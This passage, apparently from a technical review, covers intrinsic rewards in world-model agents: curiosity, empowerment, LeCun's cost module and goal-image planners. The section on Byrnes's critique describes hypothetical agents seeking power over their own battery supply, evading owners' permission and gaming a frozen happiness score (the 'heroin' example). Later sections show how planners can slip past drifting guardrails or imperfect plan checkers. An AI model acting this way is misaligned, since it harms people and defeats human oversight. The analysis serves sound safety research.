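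| Disagreement about predicted rewards | No change |

CIG takes the logarithm of the sum of the disagreement and an estimate of the noise. Both terms quadruple, so the logarithm rises by the same constant at every step, which doesn't affect the choice between rollouts of equal length. Hou and colleagues subtract the logarithm of the new error from the logarithm of the old one, so a factor common to both errors cancels. Their model predicts observations, but the factor would also cancel for latent features if the encoder stayed fixed between the two measurements.

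None of these formulas restores a feature that the encoder has discarded, and rescaling the total reward doesn't correct the balance between cups and shadows. A designer can adjust that balance by normalizing each feature separately, for instance with batch normalization, which Burda and colleagues used in their large-scale study. But giving all features the same spread is also a choice about what matters. Scaling a shadow feature from a standard deviation of 0.01 to 1 multiplies its contribution to the variance by 10,000.

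Freezing the prediction target stops it from drifting. In the large-scale study, curiosity with a frozen, randomly weighted encoder beat random play in 70 percent of the Atari games. Random network distillation also uses a frozen target, and Burda and colleagues rescale its input observations because a frozen network can't adapt to their scale. A frozen random encoder may still leave out important information, and it will never learn to include it. In *Super Mario Bros.*, agents using learned features transferred what they had learned on a daytime level to a night level, but agents using random features did not.

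Keller and colleagues' comparison suggests that no single way of training the latent state suits curiosity in every setting. When a simulated walker received its joint positions directly, a world model that didn't reconstruct observations gave some of the best transfer to new tasks. When the walker received camera images of itself instead, curiosity worked particularly well with reconstruction. Changing the representation also changed the model on which the task policy trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the curiosity reward.

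## Novelty, information gain and empowerment compared in a Dreamer agent

Plan2Explore rewards a robot for reaching situations that it can't yet predict. Empowerment, a different intrinsic reward, is high where the robot's actions have many distinct and reliable effects. *Empowerment*, a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, introduced it as the information capacity of the channel through which an agent acts.

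### Five actions, five outcomes

In the simplest case, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the next action $A$ and the state $S'$ that follows it:

$$\mathfrak E(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s).$$

The first entropy measures how varied the next states are, and the second measures how unpredictable they remain once the action is known. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that the maximizing distribution serves only to measure the agent's influence, so an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't have to choose its actions that way.

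Suppose the kitchen robot can open any one of four cupboards or the dishwasher. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that, without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. The robot's five actions have five different outcomes, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. If its wheels slip so badly that the outcome is random whatever it does, its empowerment is 0.

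Now suppose the encoder maps all four open cupboards to the same latent vector. Only two outcomes remain, so empowerment computed on latent states falls to $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The robot can still open every cupboard, so its real control hasn't changed. But if the encoder keeps a lamp's three brightness settings apart, the lamp offers 1.58 bits, so the robot now prefers it to the cupboards.

The empowerment estimate can also be too high. Dreamer's memory $h_t$ takes the previous action as an input, so the full latent state can record which action the robot chose even if its motors are unplugged. Empowerment computed on that state could be 2.32 bits for a robot that can't move. Computing it on $z_t$ alone reduces the problem, but the encoder also takes $h_t$ as an input and could copy the action into $z_t$.

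The delusion box is a more basic problem. A robot that can choose which of a million videos plays on a screen over its camera gets almost 20 bits of empowerment from that choice. Hibbard's defence against faked images doesn't help, because a good model represents which video is playing, and the robot really does control that.

### Guessing the action from its result

In a small grid world, a program can compute the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves the distribution over actions step by step. That is impractical for most learned models, so researchers often use a variational lower bound. They train a network $q$ to guess the action from the states before and after it:

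$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb E\big[\log_2 q(a \mid s, s')\big].$$

The inequality holds because the true conditional probabilities give the actions the highest possible average log-probability. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the bound is exact only if the network predicts the right probabilities, and it equals empowerment only if the agent also chooses actions in the way that maximizes the information. Guessing the action is often easier than predicting the next state. In a grid world, for example, only one action leads from a cell to a given neighbour, but a cell in the middle has four possible next cells.

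With the cupboards merged, the best guess after one opens gives each of the four cupboard actions a probability of one quarter. If the robot chooses all five actions equally often, the bound is $2.32 - 0.8 \times 2 = 0.72$ bits. This is less than the 1 bit available, because reaching 1 bit requires choosing the dishwasher half the time. A low estimate can therefore come from a lack of control, an encoder that merges different outcomes, a poor guesser or a poor choice of actions. If the transitions used to compute the bound come from imagined rollouts, it bounds empowerment in the model, which may differ from empowerment in the kitchen.

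### The same rewards on given and learned states

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested three intrinsic rewards on two kinds of agent. A tabular agent received its position and direction as its state, while a DreamerV3 agent had to learn latent states from images of the cells around it. The rewards were similar for both agents, but only novelty had the same formula.

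| Reward | Tabular agent | Dreamer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Rarity of the state among past visits | Rarity of the latent state among past visits |
| Information gain | Expected change in the transition model | Divergence between the encoder's output and the earlier prediction |
| Empowerment | Largest mutual information over one step | Mutual information over one step if all actions are equally likely |

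The main grid contains ordinary floor, walls, ice on which the agent slips at random, and lava that ends the episode. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. It starts in a corner and has to pass through a bottleneck of walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. It can then reach a larger area by a short route over ice or a longer, more reliable one.

Mantiuk and colleagues ran the tabular agent for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds. The agent discovered the most states when its reward was information gain, but it often slipped into the lava while trying to learn how the ice worked. When its reward was empowerment, it stayed in its starting state and never died. When its reward was the sum of the two, it explored most of the grid, learned to avoid the ice and made more discoveries per death.

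The empowerment agent stayed put because, under these formulas, familiar states have higher empowerment than unvisited ones. On ordinary floor, moving forward and the two turns have three distinct results, so empowerment in a familiar state is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. In a state the agent has never visited, its transition model predicts every next state with equal probability, whatever the action, so empowerment is 0.

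The Dreamer agent trained for a million steps. With empowerment as its reward, it explored the whole corner room but never got through the bottleneck, although agents with the other rewards did. Combining empowerment with information gain helped less clearly than it had for the tabular agent.

Mantiuk and colleagues then pretrained Dreamer agents with only intrinsic rewards in four simpler kinds of grid, each either harmful or harmless and either deterministic or random. They later tested the agents with only an external reward, in new grids with similar properties but different layouts or dynamics. Novelty and information gain led to better results in deterministic grids, and empowerment did better in random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as either part alone.

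### Novelty without going anywhere

During pretraining, the Dreamer agent that sought novelty had the least varied observations and actions of the agents compared. Mantiuk and colleagues attribute this to the world model, in which a few latent dimensions kept changing during training. Familiar places therefore continued to produce latent states that the agent had rarely or never counted before, so it could receive novelty rewards without exploring.

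Suppose the kitchen robot has counted 10,000 latent states, and 1,000 of them were the code for standing at the table. The novelty of that code is $-\log_2(1{,}000/10{,}000) \approx 3.3$ bits. An update to the encoder then changes one dimension of the code. The robot hasn't moved, but its position now has a new code, with a count of 1 and a novelty of about 13.3 bits. The tabular agent can't earn this reward, because a position keeps the same label throughout training.

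The visit counts in HESS, the hierarchical agent, also went out of date as its encoder changed, but they only helped it choose subgoals, whereas here the counts were the whole reward. Mantiuk and colleagues could test their explanation by having the agent recount its stored images with the current encoder after each update, or count codes from a frozen encoder. They report neither test, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If an agent with a frozen encoder still stayed in one place, that would be evidence against the explanation.

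### An agent that stays behind the bottleneck

One-step empowerment measures how many different things the agent can do next, regardless of how much space lies beyond a gap. For an agent that knows the whole grid, receives 1.58 bits per step on ordinary floor, and has a discount factor of 0.997, staying in the corner forever yields a discounted return of about $1.58/0.003 \approx 528$ bits. If passing the lava carries a 1 percent risk of death, the attempt lowers the expected return by about 5 bits and gains nothing, because the floor on the far side also yields 1.58 bits per step.

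This calculation uses the true states, and in Dreamer's latent space some places may offer more empowerment than others. In deterministic grids, the empowerment agents tended to settle near the start or in open areas far from walls and lava. In random grids they kept moving, apparently to preserve their influence as the obstacles shifted, which prepared them better for the later tests.

A longer horizon would make the bottleneck more attractive. If the agent could reach 20 cells within a certain number of steps from the corner, but 60 from the gap, its empowerment over that horizon would be 4.3 bits in the corner and 5.9 in the gap. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that highly empowered states are central, in the sense that they give access to widely different futures. But the 60 cells count only if the agent's model includes them, so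 an agent that has never seen the far side may still need curiosity to get there.

### What the two agents leave open

The two agents differ in their learning algorithms, inputs, reward formulas and amount of training, as well as in whether their states are given or learned, so the contrast between given and learned states is only suggestive. The false novelty depends on a changing code, so it can only arise with learned states. The failure at the bottleneck occurred with both kinds of state, so learning the representation can't be its only cause.

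The results for information gain depend especially on the formula. Dreamer's version measures how much an observation departs from the prediction, so, like prediction error, it rewards the agent for watching unpredictable noise (the "noisy television" problem). In the harmless random grids, the agent fixated on walls that moved at random and rarely reached the goal. Plan2Explore's ensemble disagreement would fade in this situation, so the experiment provides little evidence about information gain in general.

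The grids are also too small to test the estimate of empowerment properly. With three actions and three distinct outcomes, choosing at random already gives the maximum. For a robot with hundreds of possible movements, most of which change nothing important, choosing at random could fall far short of the maximum. Mantiuk and colleagues acknowledge that simple grids leave out the challenges of open-ended worlds.

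### Deciding which control counts

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) estimates empowerment over longer periods by replacing single actions with skills. A skill is a vector given to the agent's policy as an extra input, and it shapes the agent's behaviour for many steps. One policy learns skills that a classifier can tell apart by their results. A second policy then seeks states from which many such skills are possible.

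The method was tested in a version of Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. After a billion steps, the agent unlocked seven or eight achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agent driven by intrinsic rewards. The new agent gathered materials, made tools and avoided enemies, and early in training it built shelters.

This success depended on Ji and colleagues' decision to count only control over the agent's inventory. They left out health because counting it would have rewarded skills that lower it. In another test, a simulated ant shared an arena with a ball. When all 42 variables describing the scene counted, the ant walked to the middle of the arena. One version of the classifier also learned to recognize tiny movements, which gave high mutual information without meaningful behaviour. When only the ball's position counted, the ant walked to the ball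 and learned to kick it in different directions.

The simulator supplied those variables already labeled. A learned latent state has no such labels, so a designer who wants to count only cupboards has to find where the state represents them, which is Hibbard's matching problem again.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* shows that with a finite number of states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward, provided that the possible rewards favour no particular direction. In continuous spaces, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still be almost useless for such rewards. For example, a robot that can reliably place its fingertip at 1,024 points within one millimetre has 10 bits of empowerment, compared with the 2.32 bits it gets from opening cupboards.

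In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) reduce this effect by adding noise to the agent's actions, so that skills with nearly identical results overlap. Their method learns from recorded data and models future states as Gaussian distributions in a latent space. Training ties distances in that space to the probability of reaching one state from another, so the encoder can't double every distance without making its predictions worse. Plan2Explore's latent features have no comparable constraint on their scale.

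Other work changes the representation itself. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) study encoders trained as part of the skill classifier. Under idealized assumptions, these encoders can ignore anything irrelevant to the agent's control, such as the colour of a maze's walls. That would solve the noisy television problem, but the encoders could also discard information about whether the owner is asleep, if that doesn't affect what the robot can do.

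*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), by Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, including Zhou and Wu from the 2025 comparison, applies empowerment to an agent's changes to its own model. Its experiments measure those changes by which goals the agent can then achieve. A new code for the same table would score nothing, because it wouldn't let the agent achieve anything new. The measure avoids rewarding such changes because it uses a set of goals outside the representation.

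### Maximizing a person's empowerment

Some researchers propose that an assistant should maximize the empowerment of the person it helps. This is attractive because the assistant only has to know how to keep many options open for the person, not what the person wants.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to coding assistants. They trained an assistant on code written by people, using a language model to judge how predictable each continuation was. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.25 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, it writes the first three, which have a combined probability of 0.73, and leaves the fourth to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong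 baseline 78 percent of the time. With a simulated programmer, it raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 percent over an assistant with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the method trains the assistant to finish predictable text, which only approximates empowerment.

The main objection to empowerment is that it counts influence nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example in which a person has four possible goals and three time steps, and a robot can offer either of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches that affect none of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives $8^3 = 512$ possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets the person reach one of the goals, at any of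 the three steps, or none. That gives $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore offers the switches.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure a person's power by the goals that the person could attain:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s, g)^{\zeta}.$$

Here $C_h(s,g)$ is the probability, discounted for delay, that the person would attain goal $g$ if they pursued it, and the exponent $\zeta > 1$ favours reliable success. The switches add nothing to this sum. When Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people, they give more weight to those who have the least. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues support replacing influence with attainment, but they don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

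Helping one person can also harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximize one user's empowerment in randomly generated grid worlds. In 27 to 56 percent of the grids, depending on the assistant's abilities, a bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted randomly. Assistants that inferred the user's goal left the bystander worse off in this way in 49 to 96 percent of the grids, so the problem isn't unique to assistants that maximize empowerment. Maximizing the sum of both people's empowerment often protected the bystander, but it significantly reduced the user's reward.

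Heitzig and Potham's measure also needs a list of possible goals, each defined as a set of states in the robot's world model. They suggest deriving the list from the latent representations of large language models, so merged cupboards are a problem here too. If the owner might want any one of the four cupboards open, or the dishwasher, and can attain each of these five goals with certainty, the owner's power is 2.32 bits. If the robot's encoder merges the cupboards, the model has only two distinct goals, and the robot calculates 1 bit. The robot could then block three of the cupboards without changing its estimate of the owner's power.

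## LeCun's cost module: fixed drives reading a changing representation

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sketches an agent with many drives, some of which would keep it safe, rather than a single drive such as curiosity or empowerment. This position paper has no experiments, and LeCun, then at Meta, says almost all of its ideas come from earlier work. The agent receives no external reward. Its designers write the basic drives in advance, and those drives stay fixed while the encoder and world model they depend on keep learning.

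### How the agent plans by minimizing cost

The agent has an encoder, a world model, and an actor that searches for actions. The world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict the latent states of future observations without reconstructing the observations. Its training favours states that are informative but easy to predict, so the encoder can drop unpredictable details. A configurator adjusts all the other modules to the task at hand.

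The cost module takes a latent state $s$ and outputs one number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

The fixed drives $IC_i$ make up the intrinsic cost. LeCun's examples include pain (such as too much force on a joint), hunger (a low battery), curiosity, enjoyment of human company and praise, and discomfort at people's pain. The $TC_j$ make up the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, so the agent can pursue different subgoals at different times.

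To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs:

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t).$$

Every module is differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change to each action would change $F$ and improve the whole plan by gradient descent. Where the cost changes too abruptly for that, the actor can use another method, such as tree search. Like other planners, it replans after carrying out the first action or the first few. LeCun contrasts planning with a differentiable cost with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward function is part of the environment and the agent can learn about it only by trying actions.

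The critic trains on a memory that stores times, latent states and their intrinsic costs. It retrieves a state from time $\tau$ and the intrinsic cost from $\delta$ steps later, and in the simplest version it minimizes

$$\big(IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the kitchen robot drives away from its charger with a half-empty battery. Its hunger cost is 0 then and 0.8 two hundred steps later. The critic learns to predict 0.8 from the earlier state, so the robot can account for the battery running down even when it plans only ten steps ahead.

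### The case for drives that never learn

LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can change it. This is meant to keep the agent's behaviour from drifting toward something bad. It would prevent one of the failures described for Dreamer, whose reward head can learn from a single accident to assign more reward to the owner's button than to a clear table. The accident would not change a fixed drive to clear tables. Such a drive is also the kind of function that current-RF optimization needs.

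LeCun also argues that an objective is more robust than a programmed routine. If a chair blocks the way to the dishwasher, a scripted robot may get stuck, but a robot that minimizes a cost can look for another route.

Some of the fixed costs can serve as guardrails. If the world model predicts that the robot's arm will press against a person, a guardrail cost raises the total, and the search moves on to other plans before the arm moves. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he drew the same contrast with language models, which developers train to behave safely after the models have learned to predict text.

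According to the essay *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), explicit plans could also let people check the predicted states for catastrophes before the agent acts, if they can tell what those states represent.

The guardrails don't apply directly to everything the agent does. Planning is slow, so LeCun also has the agent train a fast policy to copy the planner's actions. This policy chooses an action from the current state without using the world model or the cost module, so it stays within the guardrails only to the extent that it copies the planner accurately.

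The rule against outside modification also prevents designers from correcting a drive in an existing agent, even if they discover that the drive was wrong from the start.

### Guardrail costs and task costs in the 2026 lecture

LeCun now works at AMI Labs, a company he helped found to develop world models. In his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, the planner applies guardrail costs to the predicted states and a task cost to the final state. If the guardrails enter as costs, the planner minimizes

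$$C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} G(s_t),$$

where $G$ is the total guardrail cost of a state. Longer plans use several levels. In LeCun's example, a traveller in a New York office wants to get to Paris. The upper level minimizes the distance to Paris and sets the subgoal of reaching the airport, and the lower level plans how to get down to the street and into a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails.

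The slides describe guardrails both as costs and as constraints, and the two can lead to different plans. Suppose a cautious plan leaves one cup on the table, for a task cost of 0.4 and no guardrail cost. A faster plan clears the table by reaching across a child, for a task cost of 0 and a guardrail cost of 0.3. The faster plan has the lower total, so the robot chooses it. Doubling the weight on the guardrail would reverse the choice. A constraint capping each state's guardrail cost at 0.1 would exclude the faster plan whatever the weights. In the 2022 design, the configurator sets these weights, and LeCun warned that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's drives, including its guardrails, hard to control.

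The AMI Labs website, like the lecture, describes agents that will use world models to plan sequences of actions "subject to safety guardrails". It lists applications including industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. Neither this description nor the slides specify how a guardrail would compute its cost.

The lecture also advises researchers to replace reinforcement learning with planning. It recommends using reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't have the predicted result. The guardrails would then have to keep working while the world model changes.

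### Byrnes's critique

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work. But he argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that the drives LeCun lists would probably produce a power-seeking agent indifferent to human welfare.

Byrnes begins with hunger, pain and curiosity. If a robot wants a full battery and realizes people might refuse to recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply, by charming its owners or by making sure it no longer needs their permission. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons, because people might hurt it or leave it with nothing interesting to do.

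Byrnes thinks removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and almost any ambitious goal, such as designing a better solar cell, is easier to achieve with more control. Treating the agent kindly wouldn't be enough either. People often return kindness because they have social motives as well as hunger and pain, and an agent without such motives might cooperate only while doing so served its other goals.

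The agent therefore needs drives that make it care about people. LeCun describes these in only a few phrases, and Byrnes tries to fill in the details. In his proposal, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. The designers then freeze this network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, and install it in the intrinsic cost.

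Even accurate ratings could reward the wrong thing. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and gives them heroin until they thank it continually. The people are happy, in the agent's company and praising it, so the situation might score close to the maximum. Byrnes concludes that nothing in the proposal gives a strong reason to expect the agent not to do this, without claiming that it necessarily would.

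The score model must also generalize correctly from the labelled frames to everything the agent will ever perceive, and the critic must generalize correctly from past experience to plans unlike any the agent has tried. Both are harder because the agent searches for plans with low predicted cost, and a mistake in either model can make a plan's predicted cost low. For example, the agent might enjoy films of happy people, start making its own, and discover that a certain visual texture produces a score that is far too high.

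The argument about hunger requires an agent that can foresee what people might do and plan around them. A planner that considers only the next few seconds of a robot arm's movement can't do that, so the argument applies more to the agents LeCun hopes to build than to today's robots. The argument about search already applies to small systems, such as the controller that learned to extinguish imaginary fireballs.

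Experience can correct the critic more easily than the score model, because the score model is frozen. If the critic underestimates the cost of a plan and the robot carries it out, the critic can learn from the high intrinsic cost of the real outcome, as long as the mistake isn't a disaster. But if the score model scores a doctored film too highly, it will do so again when the robot actually watches the film, and the critic will learn to predict the inflated score.

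Byrnes considers penalizing plans unlike past experience, as Dreamer 4 does when it keeps its policy close to human play. He sees some promise in this, but expects the obvious versions to cripple an agent's ability to learn and invent. That would be a serious loss for an agent meant to do original research, though not for one collecting items that human players have already found.

In the discussion of the essay, Byrnes guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows what those lines are.

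### A fixed cost on a moving scale

A commenter pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes latent states as input, not video frames. Byrnes replied that this might help the score model generalize but would make labelling harder. If a person is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label could depend on which of these facts the latent state emphasizes, and the labellers can't see that. Byrnes also asked how an immutable cost could work if the latent variables keep changing as the agent learns.

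A simple guardrail shows how it could fail. Suppose the third coordinate of the latent state, $s^{(3)}$, represents how hard the robot's arm is pressing on a person, and the designers write

$$G(s) = \max\big(0,\; s^{(3)} - 0.5\big).$$

A dangerous push has $s^{(3)} = 0.8$ and a guardrail cost of 0.3. Further training then halves the scale of this coordinate, and the world model adjusts. The same push now has $s^{(3)} = 0.4$ and a cost of 0. The world model's predictions are as accurate as before, but the guardrail has stopped working. Increasing the guardrail's weight doesn't help, because the cost it multiplies is 0. The critic's output doesn't reveal the failure either, because the critic correctly learns to predict a guardrail cost of 0.

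Nijjer's frozen Dreamer actor lost its first skill as the world model learned a second task without replay, which suggests that a fixed module can fail in practice when the representation it reads changes. LeCun's critic can keep adapting, but the memory it learns from would have to store observations, because stored latent states go out of date as the world model changes.

The latent state changes with the task as well as with learning, because LeCun's configurator primes perception to extract whatever matters for the current task. When the robot is clearing cups, its latent state might leave out the cat under the table, so a guardrail against running over animals would not detect it. Freezing all the weights wouldn't solve this, because the configurator would still change what the encoder extracts from one task to the next.

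LeCun also notes that gradients of the cost can flow back through perception, and he lists learning as one of their uses. If these gradients train the encoder, the encoder can lower the cost by representing a hard push as a gentle one. To prevent this, designers would have to keep the gradients from reaching the encoder, as Keller and colleagues did with the curiosity reward.

Some drives are easier to protect. Instead of applying a formula directly to the latent state, the designers could use

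$$IC(s) = \kappa\big(D(s)\big),$$

where $D$ is a small network that predicts a sensor reading from the latent state, and $\kappa$ is a fixed function of that reading. For hunger, $D$ predicts the battery level $b$, and $\kappa(b) = \max(0,\, 0.2 - b)$. When the encoder changes, $D$ can learn the new code from the real battery gauge without any human labels. LeCun suggests a similar component for a different purpose: prediction heads that encourage a JEPA to retain variables relevant to its tasks.

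This arrangement fixes the drive's formula but lets the network that supplies its input keep learning, so the drive is not strictly immutable. It also needs a sensor that measures the right thing. A robot can have sensors for battery charge, temperature and joint force, but not for whether the person beside it is happy. The drives that are easiest to keep fixed are therefore mostly those that Byrnes says could lead the agent to seek power, while the social drives meant to counterbalance them are the hardest.

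### Slower learning and new versions

Roman Leventov, replying to Byrnes in the same discussion and in two essays, suggests thinking of immutability as very slow learning. The designers could also slow down the world model's learning, or update the model only between versions, so that the critic, the interpretability tools and people's understanding of the agent could keep up. Leventov suggests that the highest-level representations might have to stay almost unchanged for five years at a time.

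Slow learning alone doesn't prevent drift. If the latent space turns by 0.1 degrees a day, it will have turned 90 degrees after 900 days, and a fixed reward for a cleared table will then be higher for a table with cups on it. Slow learning helps only if someone uses the time to test the drives and fit them to the new representation.

Releasing the agent in versions makes this practical. The designers can freeze the encoder and world model, fit the drives to a set of labelled recordings, test them, and release everything together. Learning then causes no drift between releases. The robot could still remember where its owner keeps the cups, but it might have to wait for the next version to learn to represent an unfamiliar kind of object. This gives up some of the continual learning that LeCun wants. Each version also gets a new intrinsic cost, so only the labelled recordings stay fixed from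 one version to the next.

### Translating states into words

Leventov also suggests training separate networks to translate latent states into human-readable text. A cost could then depend on a description such as "the arm is pressing on a child", whose meaning doesn't change when the encoder does. The translator would need retraining as the representation changes, and the designers could do this with captioned recordings, re-encoded each time. Leventov admits not knowing how to start training such translators alongside the critic, but doesn't consider the problem insurmountable.

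The translator can describe only what the latent state contains, so it can't mention a vase or a cat that the encoder has left out. It also has to describe predicted states, which have no captions. If the planner minimizes a cost based on the translator's output, its search will favour plans whose outcomes the translator describes as better than they are. This is Byrnes's objection applied to a different network.

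Using the translator only to check finished plans reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Suppose the check misses 1 percent of dangerous plans, with independent errors, and the planner submits another dangerous plan after each rejection. The probability that one passes within 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63$ percent. A rejected plan should therefore prompt an investigation, not just another search. One commenter on *Safety Implications* is more pessimistic about whether the states can be read at all, warning that the world model could be "a shifting inscrutable mess".

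### Changing the architecture

Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to H-JEPA, the hierarchical version of LeCun's design. This module learns how much social and self-serving drives usually contribute to the cost of a plan in each context. For example, if concern for battery power suddenly dominates a plan for the whole day, the controller makes the agent reconsider. Leventov acknowledges that the controller could fail or that the agent could tamper with it.

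Such a controller might catch an openly selfish plan. It would be less useful against the heroin plan, where the social drives contribute strongly but for the wrong reasons. It also relies on the drives' output, so if a change in the representation distorts a social drive, the controller receives the distorted value.

The same essay suggests adding critic components that judge whether a plan follows good principles of ethics, science and reasoning. Byrnes answered that he couldn't see what code to write for them, even if the only standard were one person's opinions.

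Leventov's longer reply, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent* (2023), drops the cost module from the levels of planning it covers. A language-model agent writes plans and repeatedly revises them using approved textbooks on subjects such as ethics and physics. The JEPA agent learns to turn these written plans into plans in its latent space and to explain its latent plans in words. Leventov argues that this approach would handle conflicts between drives better than adding up their costs. For example, if the agent's own destruction had infinite cost, adding up costs would never lead the agent to sacrifice itself to save someone.

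Training the planner and its explanations together could help them adapt to a changing representation. But the method requires an existing, well-aligned language-model agent, and the new agent would always depend on it for training. Leventov thinks the design would be useful only if such agents work well but need a better connection to sensory data, and considers this combination unlikely. LeCun's central safety claim also does not apply to this design, because fixed drives no longer determine what the agent does.

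### What engineers have built

Several parts of the design exist in working agents. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2 plan by minimizing a cost on predicted latent states, but that cost is the distance to a goal image, not a combination of drives. Plan2Explore has a curiosity drive. Dreamer trains a critic on latent states, though the critic predicts rewards from the environment.

The complete cost module remains a proposal. LeCun's 2022 paper gives no formulas for the social drives or the guardrails. In it, he calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the design and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals. Sacra's profile *AMI Labs* describes the company as still doing fundamental research in March 2026, with industrial tests to follow. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to IBM.

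Researchers could run a first test without a full agent by fitting a fixed guardrail to the latent states of an existing JEPA planner, continuing to train the encoder on new tasks, and measuring how often the guardrail still detects a dangerous push. Repeating the test with a retrained sensor predictor $D$ would show how much of the lost protection the retraining restores.

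## DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2: a goal image as the target in latent space

A planner that minimizes the distance to a goal embedding can start its search once the kitchen robot's owner supplies a photograph of the cup in the dish rack as the goal. The planner needs no list of drives, and the owner doesn't have to press a button, label recordings or write a formula over the latent state.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested this method in simulation, and *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested it on real robot arms. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a newer robot model whose planner also tries to minimize the distance to a goal image's features.

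### One planning step

Let $z_g$ be the goal embedding and $\hat z_T$ the latent state that the model predicts after $T$ actions. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the effects of actions, use different distances:

$$
C_{\text{DINO-WM}} = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert_2^2, \qquad
C_{\text{V-JEPA 2-AC}} = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert_1 .
$$

The first adds up the squared differences between coordinates, and the second adds up the absolute differences (the L1 distance).

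Suppose the robot is holding a cup and its latent state has only two coordinates. The current image encodes to $(0, 0)$ and the owner's photograph to $(3, 1)$. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the model predict that a movement $a$ changes the state from $z$ to $z + a$, and let a plan consist of one movement. The cross-entropy method samples five:

| Movement, and predicted state | Squared distance | L1 distance |
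|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 10 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (3, −0.5) | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 1) | 16 | 4 |

The planner keeps the best two, $(2, 2)$ and $(3, -0.5)$. Their average is $(2.5, 0.75)$, at a squared distance of 0.31 from the goal. The next five samples come from a distribution centred there, and after a few rounds they cluster near $(3, 1)$. The robot then makes the movement and takes a new image. If the cup slipped slightly and the image encodes to $(2.6, 1.1)$, the next search starts from that point.

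The two distances rank the best two movements in opposite orders, because squaring gives one large difference more weight than several small ones.

### Training data and results

DINO-WM's encoder is DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and produces 384 numbers for each patch. Zhou and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a predictor, with about 19 million parameters, on recorded movements without rewards. Their decoder only lets people view the predictions. When they also trained the predictor to help the decoder reconstruct images, success on one task fell from 92 to 80 percent.

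The recordings include 2,000 random runs through a maze, 1,920 random runs in two rooms joined by a door, and 3,000 runs of a two-jointed arm. For Push-T, in which a pusher must slide a T-shaped block into place, Zhou and colleagues made 18,500 runs by replaying expert demonstrations with added noise. The table gives success rates, in percent, over 50 pairs of starting points and goals.

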